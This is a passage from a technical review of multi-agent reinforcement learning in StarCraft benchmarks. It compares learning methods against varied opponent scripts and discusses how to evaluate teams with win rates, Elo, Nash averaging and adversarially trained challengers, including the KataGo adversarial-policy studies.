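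The held-out scripts in the LEICA experiment are also close to the training scripts. Kim and colleagues point out that a held-out configuration may differ from a training one in a single setting. In their published lists, this is true of two of the three held-out configurations in the small test and seven of the ten in the large one. All five in the middle test differ from their nearest training configuration in two settings.

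The training and held-out configurations also differ in difficulty. In the large test, 15 of the 30 training configurations have an enemy that never shoots or that moves at random, compared with one of the ten held-out ones. In the middle test, four of the ten training configurations have such an enemy and none of the five held-out ones do. The small test has no such enemies in either set. Random behaviour makes an enemy much easier to beat. When Kim and colleagues replaced 40% of the enemy's actions with random ones in the middle test, MAPPO's win rate against held-out configurations rose from 20% to 93%.

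MAPPO's drop from seen to unseen opponents follows the same pattern, at 9 points in the small test, 34 in the middle one and 36 in the large one. Some of the drop in the larger tests probably occurred because the unseen opponents were stronger, not because they were unfamiliar. Training teams directly on the held-out scripts, as Deng and colleagues did with theirs, would separate the two effects. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all faced the same opponents.

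For the same reason, LEICA's drop from 89.4% to 33.9% against unseen opponents doesn't show that training on more configurations hurts. The large test contains the middle test's five held-out configurations plus five others, and it shares none with the small test. The small test's battles also all start from the same distance.

### What a clever opponent could do to an adaptive team

In both experiments, the opponent keeps one strategy for the whole battle. An opponent that knows the team is watching could pretend to follow one rule and then switch to the other. Suppose it shoots the nearest unit until the team has settled on plan A, then starts shooting the weakest. Plan A's win rate against that second rule is only 0.3. Even if pretending weakens the opponent enough to raise the team's win rate to 0.4, the cautious plan C would have won 0.5, and flipping a shared coin between A and B would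 have won 0.6. Adapting still wins more often on average than the coin flip if fewer than 60% of opponents pretend, since the team wins 0.9 against the others, but an opponent that has studied the team would pretend every time.

Continued observation is slow to reveal that an opponent has switched targeting rules. If each shot multiplies the odds of the rule it fits by 4, five shots at the nearest unit make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of that rule. If the opponent then switches to the weakest unit, a marine that assumes the rule never changes needs to see five shots at the weakest unit to return to even odds, and two more to be 94% sure of the new rule. That is seven shots, and eight hits kill a marine. Training only against opponents that never switch does not reward a network for revising its estimate faster than this.

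An opponent could also reveal nothing by staying out of sight. Papoudakis and colleagues note that LIAM needs the other agents' actions to affect what its own agent observes, and otherwise learns only an average over the possible opponents. The opponent could instead behave differently in front of different marines, so that one adopts plan A and another plan B. In the invented example, this mismatch gives the team its lowest win rate, 0.2.

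One possible safeguard is to keep a cautious policy in reserve. *CooT* (2025) describes GSCU, a method that chooses between a response tailored to the current opponent and a fixed conservative policy. It uses an adversarial bandit algorithm, which learns from results which option to favour without assuming that the opponent behaves consistently. This limits how long an opponent can benefit from deceiving the team, but the algorithm needs results from repeated games, and a single battle provides only one.

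Another approach is to keep learning during play. In *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, Liu, Guo and Fang (2022) let an agent continue training its prediction of the other agents' actions after the main training ends. The prediction shares layers with the agent's action values, so this training also changes how the agent behaves. The agent has to see what its opponents do, which marines often can't, and the experiments used small games in which both sides can gain by cooperating. In a battle, a deceptive opponent would have even more influence, because its behaviour would change the team's network as well as the team's current estimate.

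Papoudakis and colleagues leave opponents that deceive and exploit the model for future work. LEICA's pursuit game, in which predators and prey learned at the same time, is the closest that either LEICA or SLICR has come to testing such opponents. Against MAPPO prey, LEICA predators earned a return of 168.6 and MAPPO predators earned 162.7. The prey had learned to escape, but not to mislead the particular predators chasing them.

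## How much does the choice of learning method matter?

The experiments so far mostly changed the opponents or added ways of recognising them. Another approach is to keep the opponents the same and change the learning method. If some methods reliably produced teams that perform better against varied opponents, choosing one of them would be an easy improvement.

### Value-based methods compared with each other

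Leroy and colleagues tested only value-based methods because these had the best results on SMAC at the time. They chose QMIX for its popularity, MAVEN because its exploration had helped it beat QMIX on complex maps, and QVMix because it had performed about as well as both. All three researchers had also helped to develop QVMix.

Leroy and colleagues rated all 210 teams and the script in a single Elo test on each map. On 3m, the highest-rated teams had trained with QMIX, but QVMix teams varied less, so QVMix was the safer choice for someone who trains only one team. On 3s5z, QVMix produced the highest ratings. MAVEN trailed on both maps. Its exploration mechanism may help little there, because a team can learn focus fire gradually and doesn't need all its agents to discover an unusual plan together. The paper plots the ratings without listing their values, so readers can't convert the gaps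 between methods into win probabilities.

Li and colleagues compared eight methods in SC2BA. Each method trained against all eight, including itself, on seven maps with equal teams, and both teams learned during training. QMIX was the strongest value-based method, but VDN and QPLEX finished about level with it. The best method overall was DOP, a policy-gradient method that also builds a joint value from the agents' individual values. For most of training, DOP won at least one more battle in 32 than any other method on four maps, and QMIX did so on two. Against the frozen pool of nine opponents, DOP won about 80% of its battles averaged over ten maps, and the value-based methods generally did better than the other two policy-gradient methods.

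QTRAN was the only value-based method that clearly fell behind in the battles between learning teams. Rafieioskouei and colleagues trained teams against VDN and QMIX opponents, then tested them against unseen QTRAN teams, and the win rate on 3m fell from 99% to 89%. Since the QTRAN teams were probably no stronger than the familiar opponents, the drop more likely reflects unfamiliarity than stronger opposition.

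VDN, QMIX and QPLEX did about equally well, even though they differ greatly in the joint values they can represent. Experiments in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggest a reason. A new method without QMIX's limits on these values had about the same win rate as QMIX on SMACv2. The paper attributes this to a nearly monotonic reward, meaning that an action that is good for one unit is usually good whatever its teammates do, so QMIX's limits rarely hurt its performance.

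### Five methods against mixed scripts

Deng and colleagues included the policy-gradient methods MAPPO and HAPPO in their SMAC-HARD experiments. MAPPO trains one network that gives each agent's action probabilities and a second, used only in training, that estimates the value of the state. If an action turns out better than the estimate, MAPPO raises its probability, but it limits each update so that a few lucky battles can't change the policy drastically. HAPPO updates the agents one at a time, taking into account the updates it has just made to the others, and lets each agent have its own network.

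The other methods were QMIX, QPLEX and LDSA, a value-based method that splits the task into subtasks and assigns agents to them. All five methods trained for 10 million steps against the mixed scripts and then faced the same scripts in the test. The table gives percentage win rates for ten of the 23 maps and the average over all 23.

| Map | QMIX | QPLEX | LDSA | MAPPO | HAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
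| 3m | 99 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 44 |
| 8m | 96 | 9 | 97 | 64 | 86 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 44 | 62 | 40 | 31 | 0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 68 | 0 | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| 25m | 78 | 0 | 44 | 46 | 21 |
| MMM | 99 | 95 | 88 | 33 | 88 |
| 2s3z | 41 | 43 | 77 | 87 | 75 |
| 3s5z | 36 | 11 | 19 | 72 | 67 |
| 1c3s5z | 96 | 76 | 94 | 54 | 98 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 34 | 50 | 88 | 94 | 0 |
| Average of 23 maps | 58 | 33 | 59 | 57 | 37 |

QMIX, LDSA and MAPPO have average win rates within about two points of each other, but they do well on different maps. QMIX and MAPPO differ by 20 points on a typical map. QMIX tends to win more on maps with many marines, and MAPPO on maps with stalkers and zealots, although 1c3s5z is an exception. Every method, even QPLEX, has the highest win rate on at least two maps.

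Trying both QMIX and MAPPO is therefore worthwhile when preparing a team for one particular battle. Taking the better method on each map gives an average of 67%, nine points more than QMIX alone, though part of that gain is luck because the same test results determine both the choice and the score.

The ranking also depends on when training stops. After 2 million steps, MAPPO had the highest average, at 42%, followed by LDSA at 40% and QMIX at 38%. By 10 million steps, LDSA and QMIX had both overtaken MAPPO.

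QPLEX's low average comes largely from collapses late in training. Between 2 and 10 million steps, its win rate fell from 88% to 9% on 8m, from 57% to 0% on 8m_vs_9m and from 53% to 0% on 10m_vs_11m. Deng and colleagues suggest that mixed opponents make returns more variable, which can destabilise methods that use attention, where a network learns how much weight to give each input. QPLEX uses attention to weight the agents' advantages. But HAPPO also collapsed, from 99% to 0% on bane_vs_bane. Saving the networks regularly and keeping the best version would avoid much of this loss, so the final win rates understate what these methods can learn.

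### Methods matter less than training opponents

The black-box test makes it possible to compare the effect of the method with the effect of the training opponents. The teams in both columns below trained for 10 million steps and faced the new scripts in the test. The figures are averages over 23 maps. (LDSA was not in the black-box test.)

| Method | Trained on the standard script | Trained on the new scripts |
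|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 12% | 58% |
| MAPPO | 11% | 57% |
| HAPPO | 5% | 37% |
| QPLEX | 8% | 33% |

Switching from QMIX to MAPPO changes the average by about one point in either column, while training on the new scripts instead of the standard one raises it by 46 points for both methods. After training on the new scripts, the four methods differ by up to 25 points, mostly because HAPPO and QPLEX do poorly. After training on the standard script, they differ by only 7 points, and each wins fewer than one battle in eight. So none of these methods can make up for training against a single script.

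The teams in the right-hand column had an advantage because they had already trained against the test scripts. The LEICA experiment tested every method on held-out scripts, and QMIX and MAPPO again finished within a point of each other. In Leroy and colleagues' pooled test, the training scenarios ranked in the same order on both maps, even though the best method changed.

Experiments outside StarCraft give mixed evidence. The performance of Gavin and Bronz's drones depended heavily on the opponents they trained against. But in Patwa's card game, which has no teams, the policy-gradient player beat the value-based one by 8 to 12 points under every training regime. Changing the training opponent shifted each player's win rate by less than that.

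### Why recent methods build on MAPPO

Many newer methods, including LEICA, start from MAPPO, partly because it has performed well on the standard benchmarks. In *MAGIC* (2026), MAPPO beat QMIX on all six maps tested, with an average win rate of 73% against 65%. MAPPO is also easier to extend because it has no mixing network, so a designer can add a bonus or another input without having to preserve the IGM condition.

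But a lead against the standard script may not carry over to varied opponents. SMAC-HARD includes five of the six maps in the MAGIC experiment, and QMIX did better than MAPPO against the mixed scripts on three of them (5m_vs_6m, MMM2 and corridor). Differences in settings between the two papers may explain some of the reversal.

In theory, MAPPO should have another advantage when the opponent is learning, because it trains only on battles that its current policy has just played, whereas QMIX also learns from outdated battles in its replay buffer. Nobody has tested this directly. SC2BA did not include MAPPO, but its results don't suggest that old data is a serious problem. When both teams were learning, the value-based methods improved steadily, while the policy-gradient methods tended to start well and then decline.

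### Scores of newer methods on SMAC-HARD

*MARPO* introduces a variant of MAPPO and tests it on six SMAC-HARD maps. The variant adjusts the probability of an action partly based on how well the next action turned out, and it adapts the limit on policy changes during training. The table gives average win rates in percent over the last 2 million of 10 million steps. MAT is a transformer-based method.

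| Map | QMIX | MAPPO | MAT | MARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3m | 99.8 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 3s5z | 34.9 | 71.0 | 79.7 | 87.2 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 61.4 | 85.2 | 10.3 | 94.8 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 75.8 | 97.8 | 94.4 | 97.0 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 65.2 | 53.0 | 43.2 | 74.3 |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 69.7 | 97.3 | 79.7 | 97.4 |

MARPO beats MAPPO by 8 points on average, and nearly all of the gain comes from the maps 3s5z, 2s_vs_1sc and 10m_vs_11m. The paper tested six older methods in total, including HAPPO, LDSA and QPLEX. MARPO's average lead over the best older method on each map is about 3 points. Its main advantage is that it does well on all six maps, while each older method is weak on at least one.

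Jo and colleagues tested S2Q, the method that keeps track of the second-best and third-best joint actions, on the SMAC-HARD maps 5m_vs_6m, 2s3z and 3s_vs_5z. Their learning curves show S2Q ahead of every method they compared it with, but they didn't include MAPPO, the strongest known competitor on two of the three maps. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, MAPPO won 87% on 2s3z and 94% on 3s_vs_5z, while QMIX won 41% and 34%.

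Jo and colleagues also report average win rates of 73% for S2Q and 44% for QMIX on six maps they call SMAC-Hard+. Despite the name, opponents on these maps follow the standard script, so the results don't show how either method performs against varied opponents.

### Settings, seeds and authors' own methods

Each learning method has hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate and how quickly exploration declines. Leroy and colleagues used the settings from their own QVMix implementation for all three methods, apart from slower exploration decay and different update schedules. They updated the networks after every eight battles on 3m and after every battle on 3s5z, hoping to improve results on the harder map. This may be why QMIX did best on 3m but QVMix on 3s5z. With more frequent updates, QMIX's overestimated values feed back into its training targets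 more often, and QVMix is less prone to overestimation.

Deng and colleagues used the default settings in each method's code. Most of those defaults were developed for battles against the standard script and may not suit a mixture of scripts. In the setup that Jo and colleagues took from PyMARL2, a widely used code library, random exploration drops to 5% within 100,000 steps, while Leroy and colleagues spread the same decline over 2 million steps. A team that stops exploring early has little chance to try different responses to each script. None of these groups tuned every method separately against the varied opponents, so a low score may reflect unsuitable settings.

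Researchers who introduce a method have more reason to tune it than to tune the methods they compare it with. Jo and colleagues tuned S2Q's new settings, using different values of one setting on different maps, but kept the default settings for the older methods. MARPO's advantage probably owes less to tuning, since four different choices of its new settings gave almost identical learning curves. Still, MARPO, S2Q and MAGIC each came first in the paper that introduced them, so independent tests would be more convincing.

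Leroy and colleagues trained each combination ten times, but most of the other comparisons use five runs per method. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) handles the small number of runs better than most papers by using a t-test to check which methods differ significantly from the best one. With five runs per method and a standard deviation of 15 points between runs, such a test would detect only differences above about 22 points. Runs can vary even more, as in the MARPO experiments, where the standard deviation of QMIX's win rate was 37 points on 2s_vs_1sc and 32 points on 2c_vs_64zg.

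Small differences in these tables are therefore no basis for choosing a method. Some large differences on single maps look more reliable. Deng and colleagues and the MARPO paper both found that MAPPO was about 36 points ahead of QMIX on 3s5z and about 12 points behind it on 10m_vs_11m.

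## What can a test against many opponents show?

A win rate means little without knowing the opponents and the number of games played. Testing against many opponents instead of one reduces this uncertainty, but it leaves researchers with hundreds of match results to summarise, and the usual summaries can be misleading.

### Win rates and the number of games

The simplest test plays a frozen team against a fixed list of opponents and reports the share of games it wins. Chance affects the result even though the team no longer changes. The typical size of this chance variation, the standard error, depends on the team's true win rate p and the number of games n:

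standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

At an even win rate, the standard error of a measured win rate is 11 percentage points for 20 games and 9 points for 32. Leroy and colleagues played 20 games per pair of teams in their final test, and Li and colleagues used 32 battles per evaluation. The true win rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one, so a team that wins 16 of 32 battles could have a true win rate anywhere from about 33% to 67%. A team that loses all 32 could have a true win rate of up to 9%. Near an even win rate, narrowing the margin to 5 points either way takes almost 400 games.

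Li and colleagues counted a method as the best on a map if its win rate was at least one battle in 32, or about 3 percentage points, higher than any other's. Their figures average over eight opponents and summarise five runs, so they are steadier than a single test of 32 battles, but 3 points is still a small lead.

Comparing closely matched agents can take hundreds of games. In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) trained an agent for Generals.io, a browser strategy game, and played it 529 times against the best earlier program. It won 54.8% of the games, with a 95% interval of 50.6% to 59.0%. Even after that many games, they could say that their agent was probably better, but not by how much.

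### Opponents kept out of training

A fixed list can contain opponents from training, new ones, or both. If it contains both, a single average hides any difference between an agent's results against each group. *VGC-Bench* (2025) avoids this in its benchmark for competitive Pokémon, a game in which a player chooses a line-up of creatures before the match. It gives one score for line-ups that every tested agent met in training and another for line-ups that none of them met. Separate scores can show that an agent has improved against unfamiliar line-ups while getting slightly worse against familiar ones.

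Held-out opponents can support a claim about opponents of the same sort. The tests by Kim and colleagues, for instance, cover new combinations of the script settings they chose. Opponents stop being held out if researchers keep adjusting a method until it does well against them. Even if no team has trained against these opponents, the researchers have used them to choose among trained teams, so the final win rate will be somewhat too high.

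### Cross-play tables

In a cross-play table, every team plays every other team, and each cell holds the win rate for one pairing. Straka and Schmid made one for four versions of their agent, with 2,000 games per pair and a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The first version imitated recorded human games. The second added self-play, the third also received rewards for gaining land, armies and castles, and the fourth also trained against a small pool of its predecessors. The table gives the row agent's win rate in percent.

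| | Imitation | + self-play | + extra points | + pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | – | 31 | 26 | 26 |
| + self-play | 69 | – | 28 | 22 |
| + extra points | 74 | 72 | – | 30 |
| + pool | 74 | 78 | 70 | – |

The fourth version beat the third in 70% of their direct games, but a test against only the imitation agent would show no difference between them, since both beat it 73.6% of the time. The self-play version lost 72% of its direct games against the third version, though its score in the first column is only 5 points lower.

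The number of games needed for a full table grows with the square of the number of teams. Each of Leroy and colleagues' single-method tests had 70 teams, which form 2,415 pairs, so playing 20 games per pair took 48,300 games. At 2,000 games per pair, the same test would need almost five million.

### How Elo turns a table into one number

A table with 2,415 pairings is hard to read, so researchers often reduce it to one Elo rating per team. The formula given earlier for the expected score takes its simplest form as odds:

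odds that A beats B = 10^((R_A − R_B) / 400)

A lead of 400 points gives ten-to-one odds of winning, 200 points gives about three to one, and 100 points gives a win rate of 64%.

In the Elo system, odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of two to one and B beats C at three to one, the ratings must predict that A beats C at six to one. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proved that Elo can reproduce a table of win rates exactly only if the odds multiply like this for every set of three players. The odds in the Generals.io table don't. The third and fourth versions each beat the imitation agent at odds of 2.8 to one, so the ratings should predict even games between them, but the actual odds were 2.4 to one.

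Elo's predictions fail completely if team A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each team wins half its games, so all three get the same rating, and Elo predicts an even contest for every pair, although the same team wins every game within a pair.

Real players can form circles too. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. Three of them formed a circle, including one AlphaGo version that relied on a network that judges positions and another that relied on a network that proposes moves.

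| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo's prediction | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-judging AlphaGo against move-proposing AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Move-proposing AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against position-judging AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues' extended version gives each player a rating and two other numbers, x and y. It adds x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B to the difference between the ratings of players A and B. If the players' (x, y) points are spaced evenly around a circle, each player has an advantage over the next, which a single rating can't express.

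Elo also treats a draw as half a win. In 3m, two teams that never meet finish with equal hit points, so they draw. A team that hid from every opponent would therefore keep an average rating and rank above teams that fight and usually lose, although its win rate would be zero.

The update rule wastes data as well. Leroy and colleagues set the maximum update to 10 points so that the ratings would not swing too much. At that setting, when teams are evenly matched, a game's influence on the rating falls to about a third after 70 more games. Each team played 1,380 games, but its final rating is only about as precise as a win rate over 140, with a standard error of about 30 points. Fitting the ratings to all the results at once would give every game equal weight.

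### Ratings depend on who takes part

An Elo rating summarises results against a particular set of opponents. Straka and Schmid list HASP, an older learning agent, at 1,710 points. That is exactly the rating implied by its published 77% win rate against a single program, Flobot, whose rating they fixed at 1,500. They point out that HASP had trained against Flobot.

The number of opponents of each kind matters too. Suppose team X wins 70% of its games against population-trained teams, but only 40% against self-play teams and 40% against script-trained teams. Team Y wins 55% against all three kinds. In a test with 50 population-trained teams and 10 of each other kind, X scores

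(50 × 70 + 10 × 40 + 10 × 40) / 70 = 61%

and ranks above Y. If the three kinds count equally, X scores 50% and ranks below Y. The two results describe different mixes of opponents, and someone who cares about the worst case would prefer Y under either mix.

Copies of a single team can have the same effect. Balduzzi and colleagues start with three teams, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. They then add a second copy of C, which gives B two easy opponents and A two difficult ones. If every pair plays equally often, Elo ratings fitted to the results put B about 180 points above A, which predicts that B wins 74% of their games, when it actually wins 1%.

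### Nash averaging and its limits

Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy, Nash averaging, uses the results to determine how much each opponent counts. It is based on a game in which two players each secretly choose one of the tested teams, and the payoff is the logarithm of the odds that one player's team beats the other's. The equilibrium of this game is a mixture of teams that no single team beats on average. PSRO uses the same kind of calculation to pick training opponents. If several mixtures qualify, the method takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly across teams. A team's score is its average log-odds against this mixture.

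In the circle of three, each team gets a weight of one third. With the extra copy of C, A and B still get one third each, and the two copies of C split the remaining third. All four teams score zero, the log-odds of an even game, so the copy doesn't change the scores. Fifty nearly identical teams would similarly split the weight of one team, so researchers wouldn't have to decide in advance which opponents are redundant.

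The score can jump when the results change slightly. In a circle where A beats B, B beats C and C narrowly beats A, the weights move towards half on A and half on C as A improves against C. B then scores zero, because it beats C as easily as it loses to A. Once A becomes even slightly better than C, it beats everyone, and all the weight moves to A. In one of Balduzzi and colleagues' examples, B's score then falls from the equivalent of a 50% win rate to the equivalent of 18%, although no win rate has changed by more than a fraction of a percentage point. With 20 games per pair, chance alone could decide whether A comes out ahead of C.

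Nash averaging also doesn't let the user choose how much each opponent counts, so it can't take into account that, for example, 80% of the opponents a team will meet shoot the nearest unit. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the scores may depend on only a few tasks, however much data researchers have collected. If one team in a test beats all the others, only results against that team count, so a tested team could lose every game to an odd but weak script without any effect on its score. The method can also weigh only the opponents in the test, so if all 70 teams share a blind spot, no weighting will reveal it.

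*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) describes another family of methods, based on voting. Each task counts as one vote, which ranks the agents by their scores on that task. In team battles, each opponent could count as one vote, which ranks the tested teams by their results against that opponent. This limits the influence of any one lopsided result, but fifty similar opponents would still count as fifty votes.

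### The test population of Leroy and colleagues

The example of X and Y uses the proportions from Leroy and colleagues' single-method tests, in which 50 of the 70 teams had trained in populations. The proportions were the same in their test of all 210 teams, where 150 had trained in populations, so about 72% of every team's games were against population-trained opponents.

This does not automatically raise the ratings of population teams as a group, because games within any group average out to an even score. It does matter if some teams do particularly well or badly against the way population teams fight. Population teams are the most likely to do well, since they practised against opponents of that kind. Each also faced its four former training partners in the test, though they were only 4 of its 69 opponents.

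The unequal group sizes have a larger effect on which team comes first. If population and self-play teams were equally good and script-trained teams never came first, the best team would come from a population 50 times in 60, or five times in six. Leroy and colleagues found the same share, with population teams first in five of six combinations of method and map. Teams from the same population are probably somewhat alike, which would lower the expected share. Even so, the count of first places is almost no evidence that population training is better, and that evidence has to come from comparing the groups as a whole.

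The group comparison has fewer independent results than it appears to have. Fifty population teams came from ten training runs, and five teams that trained together may share strengths and weaknesses. If ρ is the correlation between the ratings of two teams from the same population, the 50 teams are worth about

50 / (1 + 4ρ)

independent ones when estimating the group's average. That is 50 if ρ is 0, 25 if it is 0.25, and 10 if it is 1. Leroy and colleagues did not report this correlation. They did find large differences within populations, so it may be low.

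Playing more games doesn't help with this problem. The 1,380 games per team measure the win rates of these particular teams to within one or two points, but only more training runs can give a more precise estimate of how good a team the next run will produce.

The ratings of each population's best team are also inflated, because the same games were used to select the team and to rate it. Even if all five teams in a population were equally good, a standard error of 30 points would put the highest rating about 34 points above the average, which corresponds to a win rate of 55% against an average team. That advantage would disappear in a new test. Picking the best team with half of the games and rating it with the other half would remove the bias.

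The separate win rates between the groups avoid several of these problems because they do not depend on how many teams of each kind took part. The results on 3m are much better evidence that script-trained teams are the weakest than that population training is better than self-play.

### Opponents trained to find a weakness

All these tests use opponents trained or written to play well in general. An exploitability test instead trains a challenger specifically to beat the frozen team, and the challenger's success shows how exploitable the team is.

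Different papers calculate exploitability differently. Suppose a frozen team normally wins 60% of its games, and a challenger learns to beat it 90% of the time. *VGC-Bench* would report the challenger's best win rate, 90%. *MAVIPER* (2022), a method for turning team policies into readable decision trees, subtracts the usual opponent's win rate of 40%, which gives 50 points. A third definition subtracts the win rate under perfect play by both sides. In a symmetric game that is 50%, so the result is 40 points.

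Whatever the formula, the result is only a lower bound, so *VGC-Bench* recommends repeating the training and keeping the highest win rate. The type of challenger also matters. In *Learning to Contest* (2026), six agents share a resource and some of them, the defectors, try to take more than their share. In tests with one to four defectors, a lone defector gained the most, because several defectors leave less for each other to take. Testing only with four defectors would have missed the worst case.

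The best-known example of such a test comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained challengers to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The challengers could query KataGo's network but not see its weights. They trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo, because a beginner that loses every game learns little. The first challenger tricked KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search ahead. Training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

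Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained again. The new challenger lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect. The challenger won over 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training the challenger took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It also beat other strong Go programs that it had never played before, and human experts learned to use the trick.

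The same challenger loses to amateur players, who have no chance against KataGo. Each of the three therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other, and a rating based on a broad field of players would put KataGo near the top and the challenger near the bottom. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern, because a loss to an opponent that is simply stronger does not show a specific weakness.

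*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already adopted the first, which adds positions from known attacks to the program's training games. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. For the third, they built a professional-level program on a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers could still beat each defended program. The table gives some results for the first two defences, with the amount of search the defending program used.

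| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attack positions, 2023 version | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Known attack positions, 2023 version | New ring attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Known attack positions, 2024 version | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
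| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attacker | 81% | 512 |

After the nine rounds, the defended program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so it would have looked safe in a test against them. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defender's training computation. According to the project page *Iterated adversarial training*, it won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions, but only 4% when the defender searched 4,096.

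The nine rounds also showed that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, but the final attacker beat every defender in the series. Tseng and colleagues concluded that those three attackers had got stuck in training and that the defenders they faced were no safer than the last defender.

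### Tests of this kind on teams

Teams may be easier to exploit than a Go program, since they lack a shared view and usually can't search ahead, but there is less evidence about teams. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained one to four prey to escape frozen teams of two or three simulated predators. The prey saw only part of the situation. SUB-PLAY trains a separate policy for each number of predators that a prey can currently see, and shares some experience between these policies so that rare cases get enough practice.

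The rate at which predators caught or touched the prey fell to between 52% and 59% of its baseline, depending on how the experiment limited the prey's view. These figures exaggerate the predators' weakness, because the baseline prey simply moved in a fixed direction until they hit something. The comparison with prey trained through ordinary self-play is more informative. When observations went missing at random, SUB-PLAY's prey had the lowest catch rate in 47 of 50 settings.

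It is less clear that the prey found a weakness like KataGo's. They mostly fled at full speed to the edge of the map in different directions, then dodged the predators there, which looks like good play against any slower pursuer. Training still worked when the prey could not see the predators at all, which also suggests a simple general tactic. Ma and colleagues found that retraining the predators against the new prey wasn't enough to protect them, but switching between several policies helped moderately.

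Fictitious cross-play, the method of Xu and colleagues, builds this kind of test into training by having counter-teams keep learning to beat the main team. The exploitability scores given earlier for their grid battles also come from newly trained challengers. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which needs less computation because it trains no challenger. Instead, it searches for game situations in which a trained agent does badly, and Anne and colleagues note its use in simulated football. The search can find mistakes quickly, but it doesn't show whether an opponent could bring about those situations in a real match.

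None of the StarCraft experiments described so far trained a challenger against a frozen team. Littman's results suggest that QMIX teams could do badly against one, since they choose their actions as predictably as the Q-learners did. One obstacle to such a test is the amount of training needed. For each method and map, Leroy and colleagues simulated 400 million steps to train 70 teams. Training one challenger per team for 10 million steps would add 700 million.

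### What a sound test would contain

A repeat of Leroy and colleagues' comparison could avoid most of these problems without testing every team against every other.

1. Before training starts, the researchers state which mix of opponents matters, or that they care about the worst case. They also set aside two groups of opponents, one for choosing teams and one for the final test.
2. The final group includes scripts with conflicting tactics and teams from learning methods that no tested team trained against. The researchers also train some teams directly on these opponents, to check that each one is beatable.
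3. Each training run contributes one team. For a population, the researchers pick that team using only the first group of opponents. To separate the effect of selection, they also pick the best of five independent self-play runs, which takes the same number of simulated steps.
4. They publish win rates against each kind of opponent, along with the lowest, and calculate uncertainty across training runs. If they add Elo ratings, they also show how far the predicted win rates are from the real ones.
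5. They train several challengers against each frozen team, using different learning methods and random starts, and report the highest win rate with the computation it took. Each challenger then plays other teams too, which shows whether it found a particular weakness or is simply the better team.

With ten runs for each of the three training scenarios, the last step would involve 30 frozen teams. Training three challengers for each team, at 10 million steps per challenger, would take 900 million steps, more than twice as many as Leroy and colleagues used to train one method on one map. Testing only three teams from each scenario, drawn at random before anyone sees their results, would reduce the total to 270 million steps.
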